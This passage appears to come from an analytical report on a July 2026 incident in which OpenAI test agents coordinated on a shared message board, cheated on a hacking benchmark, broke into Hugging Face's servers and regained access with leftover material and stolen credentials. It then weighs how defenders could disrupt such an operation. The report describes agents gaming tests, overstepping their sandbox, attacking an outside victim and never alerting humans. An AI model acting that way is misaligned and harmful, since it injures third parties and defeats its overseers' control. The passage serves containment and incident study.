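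The agents recruited others within hours, whereas a smuggler may need months to find a reliable partner. But they could recruit only agents that OpenAI had launched, and the number of agents on the board jumped when new batches started on 10 and 11 July. Broken tasks seem to have given agents much of their motive for joining. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Withdrawing them might have kept more agents off the board than removing any coordinator, much as reducing recruitment worked better than imprisoning more members in the model of Mexico's cartels.

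The agents also trusted strangers much more readily than criminals do. They shared discoveries without asking for anything in return, and agents with identical tasks formed teams, perhaps the closest they came to kinship. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another. Within three hours, 19 agents had published cryptographic keys so that others could verify who wrote their messages. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Defenders could probably exploit this trust until the agents adapted.

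AI agents have only a loose equivalent of the fear of arrest. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would end their chances of passing, often because they thought they had already failed. One went ahead after another agent told it to do so only if it accepted "permadeath". Others hesitated or withdrew to protect their own tasks. When one agent tried to force its machine to restart and never came back, the rest warned each other not to repeat the test, but they went on cheating.

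A captured criminal may inform on his associates, but none of the July agents alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six in which an agent considered doing so. OpenAI had less need of informants because it could read the agents' reasoning as well as their messages, which Hugging Face, the victim, could not do.

Repairs were also fast. When the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, a teammate with its own copy announced a countdown, received no objection and took over. The first agent later returned and thanked it. The Cicala smugglers, by contrast, managed only one import in the six months after they lost number 3. In a few messages, an agent can pass on everything it has written down, so removing it destroys little knowledge unless the defender also finds the notes.

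### Five possible targets

Neither the July incident nor these experiments tested the removal of chosen targets from a rogue operation that was free to recover, so any comparison of targets depends heavily on inference.

| Target | Who could remove it | Likely replacement | Evidence from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agents | Whoever runs the agents | Any agent that has read the board | An accidental loss, along with many ordinary agents |
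| Communication channel | The owner of the service that hosts it | Another shared service | New messages within a day of tests resuming |
| Computing and online accounts | Each provider | Other exposed or stolen accounts | Attack on one victim stopped, other activity continued |
| Model access | The company that controls the model | A different model or an overlooked copy | Shutdown combined with many other measures |
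| Money | Banks, payment firms and cloud providers | Stolen computing | None |

### Coordinating agents

Removing coordinators could stop projects that other agents would not organise on their own, as the revival of the grading project suggests. It would also cause less collateral damage than closing a service that legitimate users need.

However, finding these agents in time is difficult. Wijk and colleagues at first thought that the successor's name referred to a phase of a project, and learned that it was an agent only on their third visit to OpenAI, in mid-August. Until then they had about 285 transcripts, which covered the agents that wrote only about 30% of the messages about the attack. The missing data kept them from recognizing a hub, as it can in a criminal network. A company that monitored its agents continuously could work faster, but it would have had little time in this case,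 because the successor's influence faded within two days.

Watching a coordinator may be more useful than removing it, because its assignments reveal what the group plans to do. This is an inference, and defenders would have little time to watch. Less than 13 hours after the agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

### Communication channels

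A shared channel is easier to identify than a coordinator, and closing it affects every agent that depends on it. The channel also stores the group's tools and notes, so erasing it could force the remaining agents to repeat work. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

The main objection to closing a channel is that agents quickly built a new board after the rebuild. The defender also loses a record of the operation unless someone copies it first. And the defender still has to remove what the agents left elsewhere. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

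A defender could instead take over the channel, as police did with LockBit's website, and post false instructions or warnings. The experiments on misinformation and the agents' casual approach to signatures suggest this could work. But nobody tried it in July, and the teams in the experiments had less reason to expect interference from a defender. False instructions could also send agents somewhere more dangerous, so an order to stop would be safer than a misleading technical tip.

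### Computing and online accounts

Victims and service providers can close accounts without knowing who runs the agents. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face had already locked the agents out before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests four days later. SecurityBrief UK reported that Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used to get in, removed their footholds and rebuilt compromised machines.

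The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July, so closing accounts protected the victim, although many agents had already stopped by then. The remaining agents found that their credentials no longer worked, and some waited for access to return. But agents could still act inside OpenAI's systems six days later. Accounts were also easy to get, since one public dataset had yielded 14 working Hugging Face credentials. Closing accounts is therefore a poor way to end the whole operation, even though it works well for protecting a particular victim.

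### Model access

Of the dependencies the agents may share, the model they run on is the strongest candidate for targeting. If they all run on the same model and a single company controls it, that company can stop all of them, no matter how many could fill each role.

OpenAI began containment on 20 July by blocking the ExploitGym test and cutting its research sandboxes off from outside networks. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using the family of research models involved and locked away their weights, the files a model needs to run. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main research model and those derived from it. Because these measures overlapped, it is impossible to tell how much the loss of model access contributed to containment. On 29 July the company found and shut down another version from the same family, which shows why a defender needs a complete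 inventory of copies.

The approach would work less well against agents using a model that anyone can download, because no company could withdraw every copy. An operation might also switch between models. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to the public. Shutting down a widely used model would cut off its legitimate users, so its owner might prefer to block only the accounts or jobs involved.

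A less drastic option is to make the same model less willing to take part. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product reduced the research models' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of the earlier level. The company has not shown that this would stop agents that had already joined a group.

### Money and computing budgets

The July agents did not need to earn or spend money, because OpenAI supplied their computing and they used other people's credentials. An operation outside a company's test environment might have to keep paying for machines and access to a model. Freezing its funds could then stop many agents at once, as most of the simulated drug groups in Naples collapsed when they ran out of cash. Agents that could steal computing would be less vulnerable. This is entirely an inference from human networks.

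OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part in the message board, which is some indirect evidence that lower computing limits might have kept many of them out. Lower limits might also have stopped long-lived agents from taking over other agents' work, but they would have made the test less useful, because OpenAI had set high limits to find out what its models could do at their best.

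### Acting before the agents can regroup

The calculation for interchangeable roles assumes that the defender removes agents before anyone can replace them. If replacement takes minutes, removing agents one at a time may never eliminate a role. The defender therefore has reason to copy the records, then cut off the model, the accounts and the channels at the same time. A victim such as Hugging Face can usually reach only some of these targets, so it would need help from the company running the model.

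Even OpenAI had little time to act. About 54 hours passed between the first message on the main board and the first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had an earlier opportunity on 27 June, when a security alert led its staff to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call decided there was no need to stop it.
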